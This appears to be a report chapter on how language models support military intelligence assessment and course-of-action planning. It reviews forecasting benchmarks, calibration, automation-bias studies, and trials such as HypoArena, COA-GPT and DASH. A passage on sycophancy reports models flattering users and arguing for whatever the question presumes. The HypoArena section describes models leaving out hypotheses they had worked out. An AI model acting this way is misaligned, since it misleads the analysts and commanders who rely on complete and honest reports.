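### Structured techniques in HypoArena

*Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) describes HypoArena, a test of how well models form hypotheses from inconclusive evidence. Its 988 cases come from research papers, company filings, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. A model removed the conclusions from each case and left the facts. Fifteen models then had to propose explanations, either directly or in a second mode where they could first work through a selection of 12 techniques adapted from a handbook for intelligence analysts, including the analysis of competing hypotheses, structured brainstorming and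 chronologies.

Another model, Seed 2.0 Pro, acted as judge. It compared two sets of hypotheses for the same case, once in each order, on criteria including grounding in the facts, insight and breadth of explanations. Zhong and colleagues turned these verdicts into ratings like those used for chess players. Without the techniques, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 came first with about 1,653 points each, followed by GPT-5.4 with 1,631. Hypotheses taken from the original expert documents scored 1,591.

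The techniques raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six, although several changes were tiny. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points and won 21% of its comparisons, up from 12%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 58 points and won 57% of its comparisons, down from 72%.

The ratings by field show a clearer pattern than these averages. The techniques helped 11 of the 15 models across finance, computer failures and accident investigations, but harmed 12 of the 15 across the three scientific fields. This may be because the scientific cases required a single hypothesis, while the others allowed as many as the evidence supported, so a technique for generating alternatives could help more. Intelligence questions are more like accident investigations than scientific cases, so the result is mildly encouraging for military use.

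Zhong and colleagues also describe "candidate compression", in which some models worked out several plausible explanations but submitted only a few of them. In a bridge assessment, the finished draft could omit the hypothesis "closed" even though it was in the table. Staff can require the draft to list every hypothesis from the table and use an ordinary program to check that it does.

The reliability of the ratings depends on the judging. Human experts compared 1,500 pairs, and their overall ranking of the models nearly matched the judge's (correlation 0.98), although they agreed less in biomedicine. But when the same judge scored each submission separately from 1 to 5, nearly every average was above 4, and the hypotheses from the expert documents moved from eighth of 31 entries to first. Neither method rewards a model for being right about the actual cause. The test also has no military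 cases, and because models chose among 12 techniques, it does not isolate the effect of competing hypotheses.

### Calibration and the Brier score

A probability can be tested against what happens, though not from a single case. Of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70%, about 70% happen. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For n forecasts it is

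Brier score = [(p₁ − o₁)² + … + (pₙ − oₙ)²] / n

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 for something that does not happen scores 0.64, and the same forecast scores 0.04 if it does happen. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gives as a baseline.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 are the same prediction if only yes or no counts. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, they score 0.30 and 0.90 if the event does not happen. Forecasters also get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. One who believes an event has an 80% chance of happening can expect 0.16 by saying so, 0.20 by claiming certainty and 0.25 by giving an even chance.

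A low Brier score may only mean that the questions were easy. If 5% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who answers 5% every time is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.0475, but cannot tell a commander which events are more likely than others. Comparing forecasters is therefore fair only if they answered the same questions or their scores are corrected for difficulty.

### Forecasts by models and by skilled people

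The human standard for judging likelihood comes from intelligence research. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a tournament that IARPA started in 2010, in which teams looked for the best ways to collect and combine forecasts of world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, found that a small group of volunteers was consistently much more accurate than the rest, and named them superforecasters.

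ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025, had a Brier score of 0.101, while the superforecasters had 0.081. By July 2026 the gap had almost closed. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. These systems add other steps to querying a model. Cassi's, for example, splits the question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models.

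The superforecasters in this comparison last answered in 2024, on different questions. The institute adjusts for this with a statistical estimate that it acknowledges is growing less reliable. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, although discussion and updating are central to their normal method. This objection is reasonable, even though Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

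Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the current price, so a model can copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated in August that no forecaster on the benchmark, human or machine, had reliably beaten the price. This matters for a headquarters because there is no betting market on the Darvesk bridge, so a model would have no price to copy. The benchmark's other questions, generated from data such as share prices and ACLED's conflict records, avoid this problem, and AI systems do better on them. But these questions favour looking up past figures and extending a trend.

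The best evidence comes from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that set ten of its professional forecasters against AI systems on 99 questions between January and April 2026. The systems could not see the professionals' answers. On a scale where zero means equal accuracy and a negative score means the systems did worse, the combined forecast of the ten leading systems scored −1.25 against the combined human forecast, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In the previous comparison, in mid-2025, the score was −20.03. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals had led every tournament "by a large margin" no longer holds.

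Nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual system. Metaculus's own entries, each using one model with a fixed prompt and a news service, did not reach the top ten. A staff that asks a chatbot for a probability is therefore unlikely to get the accuracy of the leading systems.

Neither comparison gives a separate score for geopolitics. Metaculus's questions ranged from car deliveries to elections and had clear answers within months. Intelligence questions often depend on secret or deceptive evidence, and some never get a clear answer. A staff can measure its own model's accuracy by recording each probability and later noting the outcome, but this takes time, because even with 100 judgments of 70%, chance alone could move the share that come true by about nine points either way.

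### What models mean by "unlikely"

Most assessments express probability in words, so a model with a well-calibrated estimate can still mislead readers if it picks the wrong word. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models what percentage they attach to eleven expressions and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people, but tended to give higher percentages for all except "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". "Possible" averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. Readers will therefore tend to take "unlikely" in a model's draft as a lower probability than the model attaches to the word.

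In a second test, each model turned a probability into a word, then turned that word back into a number in a separate conversation. The average error was 4.5 percentage points for GPT-5.5, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for the small Llama 3 8B. Answering 50 every time would give an average error of 25. Even an error of 4.5 points can matter, because "roughly even chance" covers only ten points in the American standards, and a probability of 52% that comes back as 57% moves from that category to "likely".

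Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, tested whether models are more often correct when they use more confident words. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 express their confidence in words when answering questions, and gave each word the value that people attach to it. The words predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on one set of school mathematics problems. Both models are much less capable than those of late 2026.

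A simple remedy is to ask the model for a number and have an ordinary program look up the official word for it. This makes the wording consistent and excludes "possible", which is not on the scale, but the number may still be wrong.

### Drafts and the analytic standards

Suppose a model drafts this sentence about the bridge:

> We have high confidence that the Darvesk bridge is likely to be open, which shows how recklessly the enemy is rushing supplies forward.

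It breaks several of the American standards. It puts confidence and likelihood in the same sentence, cites no source, presents a guess about motives as a finding, and uses loaded language. A second model with the standards in its prompt could probably detect all of these faults. It would be less likely to detect that "high confidence" is unjustified, because that requires knowing that the only evidence is one second-hand news item and an undated limit.

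Software can help most with the standard that sources be traceable. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the rival hypotheses, and how analysts weighed their sources, usually get lost when the work is condensed into a finished document, and argues that AI tools could record them. A saved table of hypotheses would let a reviewer see why the staff rejected "closed". A model's explanation of its own judgment is weaker evidence. When Petridis and colleagues asked models to explain their numbers, most gave more consistent answers but were still biased towards high numbers. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes got the scale backwards, and once gave "impossible" a probability of 90%.

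Independence from politics is harder to check. A model can pick up political leanings from its training text, the developer's fine-tuning or standing instructions that the analyst never sees, and the same leaning would then affect every draft. This is a practical concern in the United States. *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026), a repost of a Politico story, reports that President Trump and senior intelligence officials have vowed to remove an alleged left-wing bias from the intelligence agencies. Staff can partly test a model for political leanings by swapping the names of the two sides in otherwise identical reports and comparing the probabilities it gives. Muki and Owolabi's experiment with loaded wording suggests that some models would fail this test.

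Models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Developers fine-tune assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Anthropic researchers found in 2023 that people often prefer answers that match their own views. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. An officer who asks "Why is the bridge open?" is likely to get a good case that it is open, and may get an equally good case that it is closed by asking the opposite question.

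The staff can test for this too by asking for the probability that the bridge is open in one conversation and the probability that it is closed in another. The two should add up to 100%. If the answers are 70% and 55%, the model's estimate depends on the wording as well as the evidence. A neutral question, such as "What is the condition of the bridge?", reduces the problem, unless the officer has revealed the preferred answer earlier in the conversation.

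### The CIA's first machine-written report

On 9 April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in a speech in Washington that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports Ellis's plan to build AI "coworkers" into the agency's analysis software, where they would draft key judgments, edit for clarity, check drafts against analytic standards and flag trends for people to review. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts", Ellis said, but drafting a key judgment means choosing which explanation to put forward, which is a large part of the thinking. Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

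Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) puts the timetable for the coworkers at two years. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, citing Politico, reports that the agency tested 300 AI projects in the previous year and that people will continue to make the important decisions.

Press accounts of the speech do not give the report's subject, its sources, the model that wrote it or its accuracy. They also do not make clear whether anyone checked the report before release or whether any policymaker relied on it. Somebody presumably chose the question and the material, although Semafor describes the report as written without human involvement. It may not have been an assessment, since "intelligence report" can also mean an account of newly collected information. The agency has reasons to keep the subject and sources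 secret. It could still protect both while publishing an average Brier score for machine-written judgments and its analysts' score on the same questions.

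## What happens when analysts use the tools

Most tests of language models score what the model writes, but in a headquarters, an analyst reads that text, decides how much of it to believe and then writes the assessment. A brigade using a model that is right 95% of the time could still get worse assessments if its staff stop checking for errors.

### Twenty-nine soldiers and fifty articles

At the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, Nitzl and colleagues gave 29 soldiers 30 minutes to brief a commander on the sarin attack that killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. The soldiers were 20 to 33 years old and studying for a master's degree in intelligence. The American, British, French and German governments blamed the Syrian air force for the attack, while Syria, Russia and Iran said a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of the gas. The United States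 responded to the attack by firing cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield.

Everyone worked from the same 50 news articles, some from French, Russian, Arabic and Persian sites. About a third were directly useful, a third mentioned the attack only in passing, and a third had nothing to do with it. All 50 contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for those words could not pick out the useful ones. Fourteen soldiers, chosen at random, used deepCOM, a system that searched and summarised the articles with a language model and automatically tagged names, places and dates. The other 15 had the same screen, but with a keyword search, the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and no tags.

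For the first 25 minutes, participants answered questions in note form. They had to cite an article for each answer so that they could not rely on guesses or memory. In the last five minutes, they used NATO's five-step scale to rate how likely statements were to be true, and said how confident they were in each rating. Seven military intelligence specialists did the same task without the AI functions or a time limit, and took an average of 3 hours 49 minutes. Their answers served as the answer key.

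| Average result | With AI | Without AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the questions | 18.2 | 11.5 | 0.007 |
| Distance from the specialists' probabilities | 0.85 | 1.04 | 0.047 |
| Distance from the specialists' confidence | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the tools had no effect. The soldiers with AI scored 59% higher on the questions, but the groups were small and scores varied widely within them, so the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 12 points. Their probability estimates were also closer to the specialists'. For example, the specialists thought it "highly unlikely" that the gas was anything other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Most of the AI group agreed, while the average answer in the group without AI was only "unlikely".

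Nitzl and colleagues had expected better results to increase confidence, and suggest that time pressure prevented this. But NATO's confidence scale rates the quality of the available information, and both groups had the same 50 articles, so higher confidence in one group would have been a bad sign.

The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers, such as "insurgents" or "cruise missiles". On questions that called for comparison and argument, the differences were not statistically significant. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as information becomes more complex and ambiguous, but their data only partly support this. On two of the three sets of these questions, the AI group's average was more than 70% higher, but scores varied so much that chance could explain the difference. Both groups were also running out of time by then. On the other set, which came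 early, the gap was only 14%.

The AI search also failed two trick questions, because the model always finds some passage that might fit. One asked which other nations took part in the American strike, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The right answers were "none" and "nothing".

The experiment used one scenario and only text. It tested three functions together, so it cannot show which helped. Participants who noticed something the specialists had missed got no credit for it. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would value the tools even more than students did, but experienced analysts may have less to gain. The system dates from 2024 or earlier, and current models would probably find more. One of the four authors worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper declares no conflict of interest.

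### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can cause errors of commission, such as copying a wrong answer from the search into a report, and errors of omission, such as missing the eyewitness at the bridge because the summary left the account out. The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

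Trusting automated systems too much and trusting them too little have both contributed to deaths. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, describe two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air defence units killed three people. The system's automatic identification had failed, and the units' established practice was to accept its output. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the correct output of the ship's combat system.

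Carelessness is only one reason analysts accept wrong answers. The *Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also looks at technical design and at how organisations work. An analyst is more likely to accept a wrong answer about the bridge if it takes three clicks to see the sources, or if headquarters praises whoever reports first.

### Experiments on automation bias

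Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

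People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. The estimated chance was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Changing an answer is the right response to good advice, so these figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, focusing on wrong advice. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice against the picture. Across all of these rounds, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were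 about 8% and 18%, after adjusting for differences such as sex and attitudes to AI.

Training may explain the gap, but the study cannot show that it does. In practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The public also took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

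Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably much too high. The study counts 516 rounds for the cadets, close to the total for easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 = 524). The advice was correct in only about half of them, so the cadets would have had to reject nearly nine out of ten correct answers. More likely, the count includes rounds in which a cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change.

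Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

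People may defer to other people as much as they do to AI. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at Britain's defence laboratory, tested whether 295 members of the public could tell real faces from synthetic ones. Participants followed advice about equally often whether it supposedly came from an AI or from people. Those who reported always using the advice were about 8 percentage points less accurate than those who ignored it. Because the advice was wrong half the time, relying on it was bound to reduce accuracy.

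### When the advice is an argument

All these experiments showed people a short verdict, such as "enemy aircraft". A language model also gives reasons, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with various kinds of help from a model. When the model was wrong, the odds of a correct answer were less than half as high for people who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning as for people who had no help. The harm was smaller, and not statistically significant, for people who saw only the verdict and for people whose help did not include a verdict.

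A headquarters could therefore show analysts the relevant passages first and reveal the model's conclusion only after they have written down their own. This would add a few minutes, and it would create a record of how often analysts changed their minds after seeing the model's conclusion and whether the change was an improvement.

Doctors show similar behaviour. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians who used a leading language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Readers can also be too sceptical. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, 57 computer science students judged recommendations taken from reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre. They disagreed with the advice more often when told that an AI had produced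 it.

There is very little comparable evidence on intelligence analysts. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 32 analysts, in which training made them better at recognising AI-made images. The experiment did not test whether analysts notice false sentences in summaries. Palmieri and colleagues call human oversight the most often proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI for open-source intelligence. They single out a design by Mukhopadhyay and Luther for its principled checkpoints, at which analysts review the work of AI agents, but point out that its developers did not test whether the analysts catch errors. Rules that require human review therefore assume that reviewers will catch errors, which hardly anyone has tested in this field.

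### Pfaff's argument

Debora Pfaff of the National Intelligence University argued in the CIA's journal in June 2026 that checking a model's answers is not enough, because the model has already influenced the questions. Earlier technology, such as new sensors and faster computers, mostly changed the material that analysts received. Generative AI takes part in the reasoning by suggesting how to frame a problem and which options to consider before the analyst has weighed the evidence, and it does so again each time the analyst returns to it.

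Suppose a commander wants to know where armour can cross a river, and an officer asks a model whether the Darvesk bridge is open. The model offers three hypotheses about the bridge, the officer asks about each, and an hour later the staff has a careful assessment of the bridge. Every sentence in it may be true and properly cited, but nobody has looked for a ford.

Pfaff also warns that models may pull analysts towards the most common interpretation and may reduce the exchanges with mentors that teach junior analysts to judge evidence. Pfaff recommends recording what the AI contributed and with which prompts, using several models, and keeping formal methods of dissent such as devil's advocacy. The article draws on theories of how people think with their tools and does not report a new experiment.

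Research on chatbots supports the concern about framing, but suggests that the officer's own frame can also influence the model, which then reinforces it. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports a Princeton study in which a popular chatbot's normal replies had much the same effect as showing people only evidence that confirmed their views. Users became more confident but got no closer to the truth. The remedy is partly the same, since a colleague who has not seen the conversation can ask about the ford.

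### Convergence and skill loss

There is fairly good evidence that language models make people's work more alike, though it comes from outside intelligence work. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser published an experiment in which people wrote short stories with or without ideas from a language model. Readers rated the stories with AI ideas as better on average, but those stories were more alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist who worked with the Air Force Research Laboratory on a paper on the subject, told Defense One that models may discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that help them find rare exceptions.

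Sharing a model can make a team less likely to consider an explanation, even if it makes each analyst more likely to do so. Suppose three analysts work separately, and each has a 40% chance of considering whether the lorries used a temporary bridge. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If all three instead get the same answer from a model that has a 60% chance of suggesting the bridge, and none of them looks further, each analyst's chance rises to 60% but the team's falls to 60%. Using different models would help only if they miss different possibilities.

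The best evidence on learning comes from a randomised trial of staff at Boston Consulting Group. Those who used ChatGPT for data science tasks outside their skills scored 18 to 49 percentage points higher than colleagues without it. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they answered technical questions about as well as the others, so they had neither lost nor gained skill. Pfaff fears that junior analysts will likewise fail to build skills. This may matter because, in the mammogram experiment, the least experienced radiologists were the worst at resisting wrong suggestions.

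Evidence that existing skills decline is thinner. Just Security, which applies this research to the national security workforce, cites a study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. At four Polish centres, their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from about 28% to 22% after they began using AI in other examinations. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so something else may explain the fall, and spotting a growth is a very different skill from weighing reports. Still, an army has to plan for days when the network is down. Staff who work unaided only on those days will be out of practice when mistakes do the most harm, so exercises should include some assessments without the tools.

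### Does the time go to judgment?

Supporters reply that the tools take over searching and sorting, which leaves analysts more time to think. The Munich experiment provides some evidence for this. The soldiers with AI also made better probability estimates, presumably because they had found more of the facts.

*Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examined financial analysts' reports after the data company FactSet added an AI platform, and found that the analysts' forecasts became less accurate. Machine forecasts based on essentially the same information did not become less accurate, so the information was as useful as before. The researchers attribute the decline to how the analysts processed the information, or to their failure to process it.

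Staff may also use the time they save to write more. In an Army exercise described in Small Wars Journal, intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages with a language model, whereas in earlier years they had rarely exceeded three. At two minutes a page, a commander would need 40 minutes instead of six to read one. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, argues that the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now the willingness to say no. Robert Dover of the University of Hull, writing for Centrum Balticum, expects no labour saving in the short to medium term, because using models well takes careful procedures and a lot of human work.

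Published time savings rest on very different kinds of evidence.

| Reported saving | Basis |
|---|---|
| deepCOM speeds up analysis | Opinion of its 14 users, who gave it 3.9 out of 5 |
| 30 minutes instead of 3 hours 49 | Students with a time limit compared with specialists who had none |
| Investigation of aviation accidents 30% shorter | A result by Perboli and colleagues on labelling documents, which Nitzl and colleagues cite |
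| Targeting 100 times faster with the US Maven system | Comparison of a 20-person unit with a cell of over 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war |
| Minutes instead of hours or days in the 2026 war against Iran | Press report that Kahn and colleagues cite |

None of these is a controlled measurement of how long intelligence analysts take. The comparison of 30 minutes with nearly four hours doesn't show a saving, because the specialists gave fuller answers. The hundredfold gain for Maven, which combines image recognition with other data, matches the ratio of staff numbers, so it may be a saving in staff rather than time.

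Nitzl and colleagues fixed the time and measured the quality, which allows only a rough estimate of the time saved. If the soldiers without AI had continued at the same pace, they would have needed about 40 minutes to reach the score that the AI group reached in 25, a saving of 37%. That estimate leaves out the time a supervisor would need to find wrong answers like the two the AI search gave. A fair test would measure the time until a reviewer approved the assessment, and would include planted errors to see whether anybody caught them.

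## Generating and comparing courses of action

After judging the state of the bridge, the staff has to plan the brigade's move. It works out what each course of action would require and what could go wrong, and the commander chooses between them.

### How a staff plans

Suppose a higher headquarters orders the brigade to reach a town east of the river within eight hours. Planning begins with mission analysis, in which the staff lists the tasks that the order states or implies, the limits on the brigade, the known facts and the assumptions. Crossing the river is an implied task even if the order does not mention it. "The Darvesk bridge can carry tanks" is an assumption until somebody confirms it.

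The staff then develops courses of action. US Army doctrine requires each one to be feasible with the time and forces available, acceptable in losses and risk, suitable for the mission, clearly different from the others, and complete. Officers wargame each option by playing through the enemy's likely reactions and the brigade's replies. They compare the results on criteria such as speed and losses, the commander chooses one option, and the staff writes the orders.

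| Step | Text work | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Mission analysis | Finding tasks, limits and assumptions in the order | Distances, travel times, vehicles available |
| Developing options | Describing what each unit does and why | Whether units can arrive on time with enough fuel |
| Wargaming and comparison | Recording reactions, explaining trade-offs | Losses, ammunition, chances of success |
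| Orders | Writing instructions for every unit | Timetables, coordinates, road space |

Current language models can do much of the arithmetic as well as the text work, but dedicated programs are still easier to test.

### Earlier planning aids

Military planners used calculation aids before they had computers. In the Second World War, British controllers used a simple rule called the "Tizzy angle" to set courses for fighters intercepting German bombers. *From Data to Victory* (Grossman and Goldman, 2026) reports that the rule saved several minutes and raised the interception rate to about 90% when the bombers' altitude was known.

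In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician working for the US Air Force, devised a general method for linear programming, which finds the cheapest plan within a set of limits. Suppose x₁ vehicles use the bridge and x₂ take a detour, and each vehicle needs h₁ or h₂ hours. An optimiser then minimises

h₁x₁ + h₂x₂

on condition that x₁ + x₂ equals the number of vehicles and x₁ does not exceed what the bridge can take. The result is the best possible plan for the figures entered. If somebody enters a limit of 60 tonnes for a bridge that holds 20, the optimiser will send heavy vehicles over it.

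Rule-based planners store experts' knowledge as instructions, such as "a unit crossing a river needs engineers and covering fire". DARPA funded DART, a planning and scheduling program that helped US staffs arrange transport for the 1991 Gulf War. *Simulation-Based Decision Support for Military Planning* (Seehuus, Rise and colleagues, 2019) proposed computer assistance for wargaming, which officers traditionally did by moving pieces on a large map. Such simulators usually follow experts' rules, which makes their results easy to interpret and repeat, as *IFPV* (2026) points out. But somebody had to turn written orders into data before such programs could use them.

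### What a language model adds

A language model can read the order itself, propose several options, explain each in ordinary language and revise it when the commander objects. It can also call a simulator by writing a request in a fixed format, such as one for a route between two points for a 62-tonne vehicle. Ordinary software calculates the route and returns the result to the model's prompt. *IFPV* divides the work in this way, with language models drafting the plans and a separate simulator playing them out with movement, weapon ranges, random hits and damage. The simulator cannot correct a bad request, however. If the model leaves out the vehicle's weight, the software may return a route that only lighter vehicles, such as lorries, can use.

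*On Large Language Models in National Security Applications* (2024) describes an early American example, Hermes, which the Marine Corps and the company Scale AI built to help planners combine data, form hypotheses and refine courses of action. Experiments at Marine Corps University showed that language models could improve planning, but people had to watch for hallucinations and built-in biases.

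### COA-GPT

Goecks and Waytowich (2024), in *COA-GPT*, published an early experiment with measured results. They worked at the US Army Research Laboratory and used two older OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4 Vision. Their system worked in five steps:

1. A standing prompt told the model to act as a commander's assistant. It included a few lines of doctrine on kinds of manoeuvre, attack and defence, and asked the model to explain why each plan was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others.
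2. The user supplied the mission, the terrain, and the type and position of every unit. In one version, the model also received a map image.
3. The model wrote a plan with a name, a short explanation and one command for each friendly unit. A unit could either move to a point and fight whatever it met, or attack one particular enemy unit.
4. A person could ask for changes in ordinary language.
5. A simulator carried out the commands and counted the results.

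The researchers simulated the battlefield in StarCraft II, a science-fiction strategy game, after changing the speed, range and strength of its units to resemble those of real units. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective. The game's standard program controlled the enemy, which defended fixed positions at three crossings while one aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed, and lost 10 for each friendly unit lost and each retreat over a bridge.

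For each version of the system, the researchers generated five plans and ran each plan ten times. Even without human feedback, the text-only version scored higher on average than earlier AI systems, one of which had needed training on 112,000 simulated battles. The best version's average score was 3.4% lower than that of a human expert who controlled the units with a mouse and keyboard. Because the game is mostly deterministic, repeating a plan adds little information, so the effective sample size for each version is closer to five than to 50.

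The human feedback was the same two instructions every time. The second instruction specified which unit should take one of the bridges and split most of the other units into two groups, each heading for enemy artillery. Those details are a large part of a plan, so the improvement that followed shows mainly that the model could follow instructions.

COA-GPT's plans also led to more friendly losses than the other methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because each unit followed its first command for the whole battle, while the human expert and the other systems could react. The score partly hides these losses, since destroying one enemy unit offsets losing a friendly one. *WARBENCH* (2026), which argues for testing models against legal and ethical limits, warns that rewarding only casualties and captured ground can reproduce the mistakes of attrition warfare. *MA-Bench* (2026)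 notes that simulated results do not show whether a plan follows doctrine. It grades plans against experts' checklists, with more weight on severe errors and no credit for fluent writing.

The prompt also stated that the four bridges "can be used to cross this river", so the model never had to plan with doubtful intelligence about a bridge, which is the Darvesk staff's main problem.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

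The US Air Force has run a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The team responsible for its Advanced Battle Management System leads the trials with the Air Force Research Laboratory and the 805th Combat Training Squadron. In the second and third trials, six companies and a military team built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The Air Force divides command and control into roughly 50 decisions, and each of the 2025 trials covered one of them.

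| Trial | Task | Reported speed | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, 2025 | Finding possible actions against a target or other object | Seven times faster | No more mistakes than people |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Matching weapons to targets | Less than ten seconds | Similar to people; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Generating courses of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Best tool 97% usable; people 48% |
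| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | Five or six taskings in the time of one | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommending actions and generating courses of action | No figure | No figure |

Official accounts of DASH 2 differ on how much faster the machines were than humans. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, whose reporter watched part of the trial, reports that Colonel John Ohlund, the head of the Advanced Battle Management System team, said the machines were 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude compared ten machine plans in eight seconds with three human plans in 16 minutes, which makes the machines 400 times faster per plan. The two speed figures presumably measure different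 things.

Ohlund said the software made errors at about the same rate as humans, while Claude said the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and an officer needs more expertise to catch those than to catch an absurd plan. In *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the Air Force's own account, Henley (2025) reports an estimate that one correction to the 70% tool would have raised its validity above 90%.

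The 97% in DASH 3 comes from another official account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The Air Force ran the trial and judged which plans were "viable and tactically valid", but it did not publish the criteria, the number of plans or the scores of the other six tools. The comparison is also between the best tool and a typical human result. With seven tools in the trial, the highest score will tend to overstate how good that tool is, even if all seven are equally good.

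In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Ohlund acknowledged that the conditions were hard on the human planners. The organisers gave them about 20 pages of new material and an hour to work on problems outside their normal training, and deliberately put them under stress. One participant had only two years' training. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and converted the written briefing into a form its software could use. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. Ashley Nguyen, a lieutenant who took part, called some of the output "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point.

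The Air Force has not said which tools used language models. Some probably did, judging by Ohlund's remark that his team saw no hallucinations but remained wary of language models unfamiliar with military jargon. But an optimiser could also produce a ranked list of weapons, so DASH is better evidence for automated planning in general than for language models.

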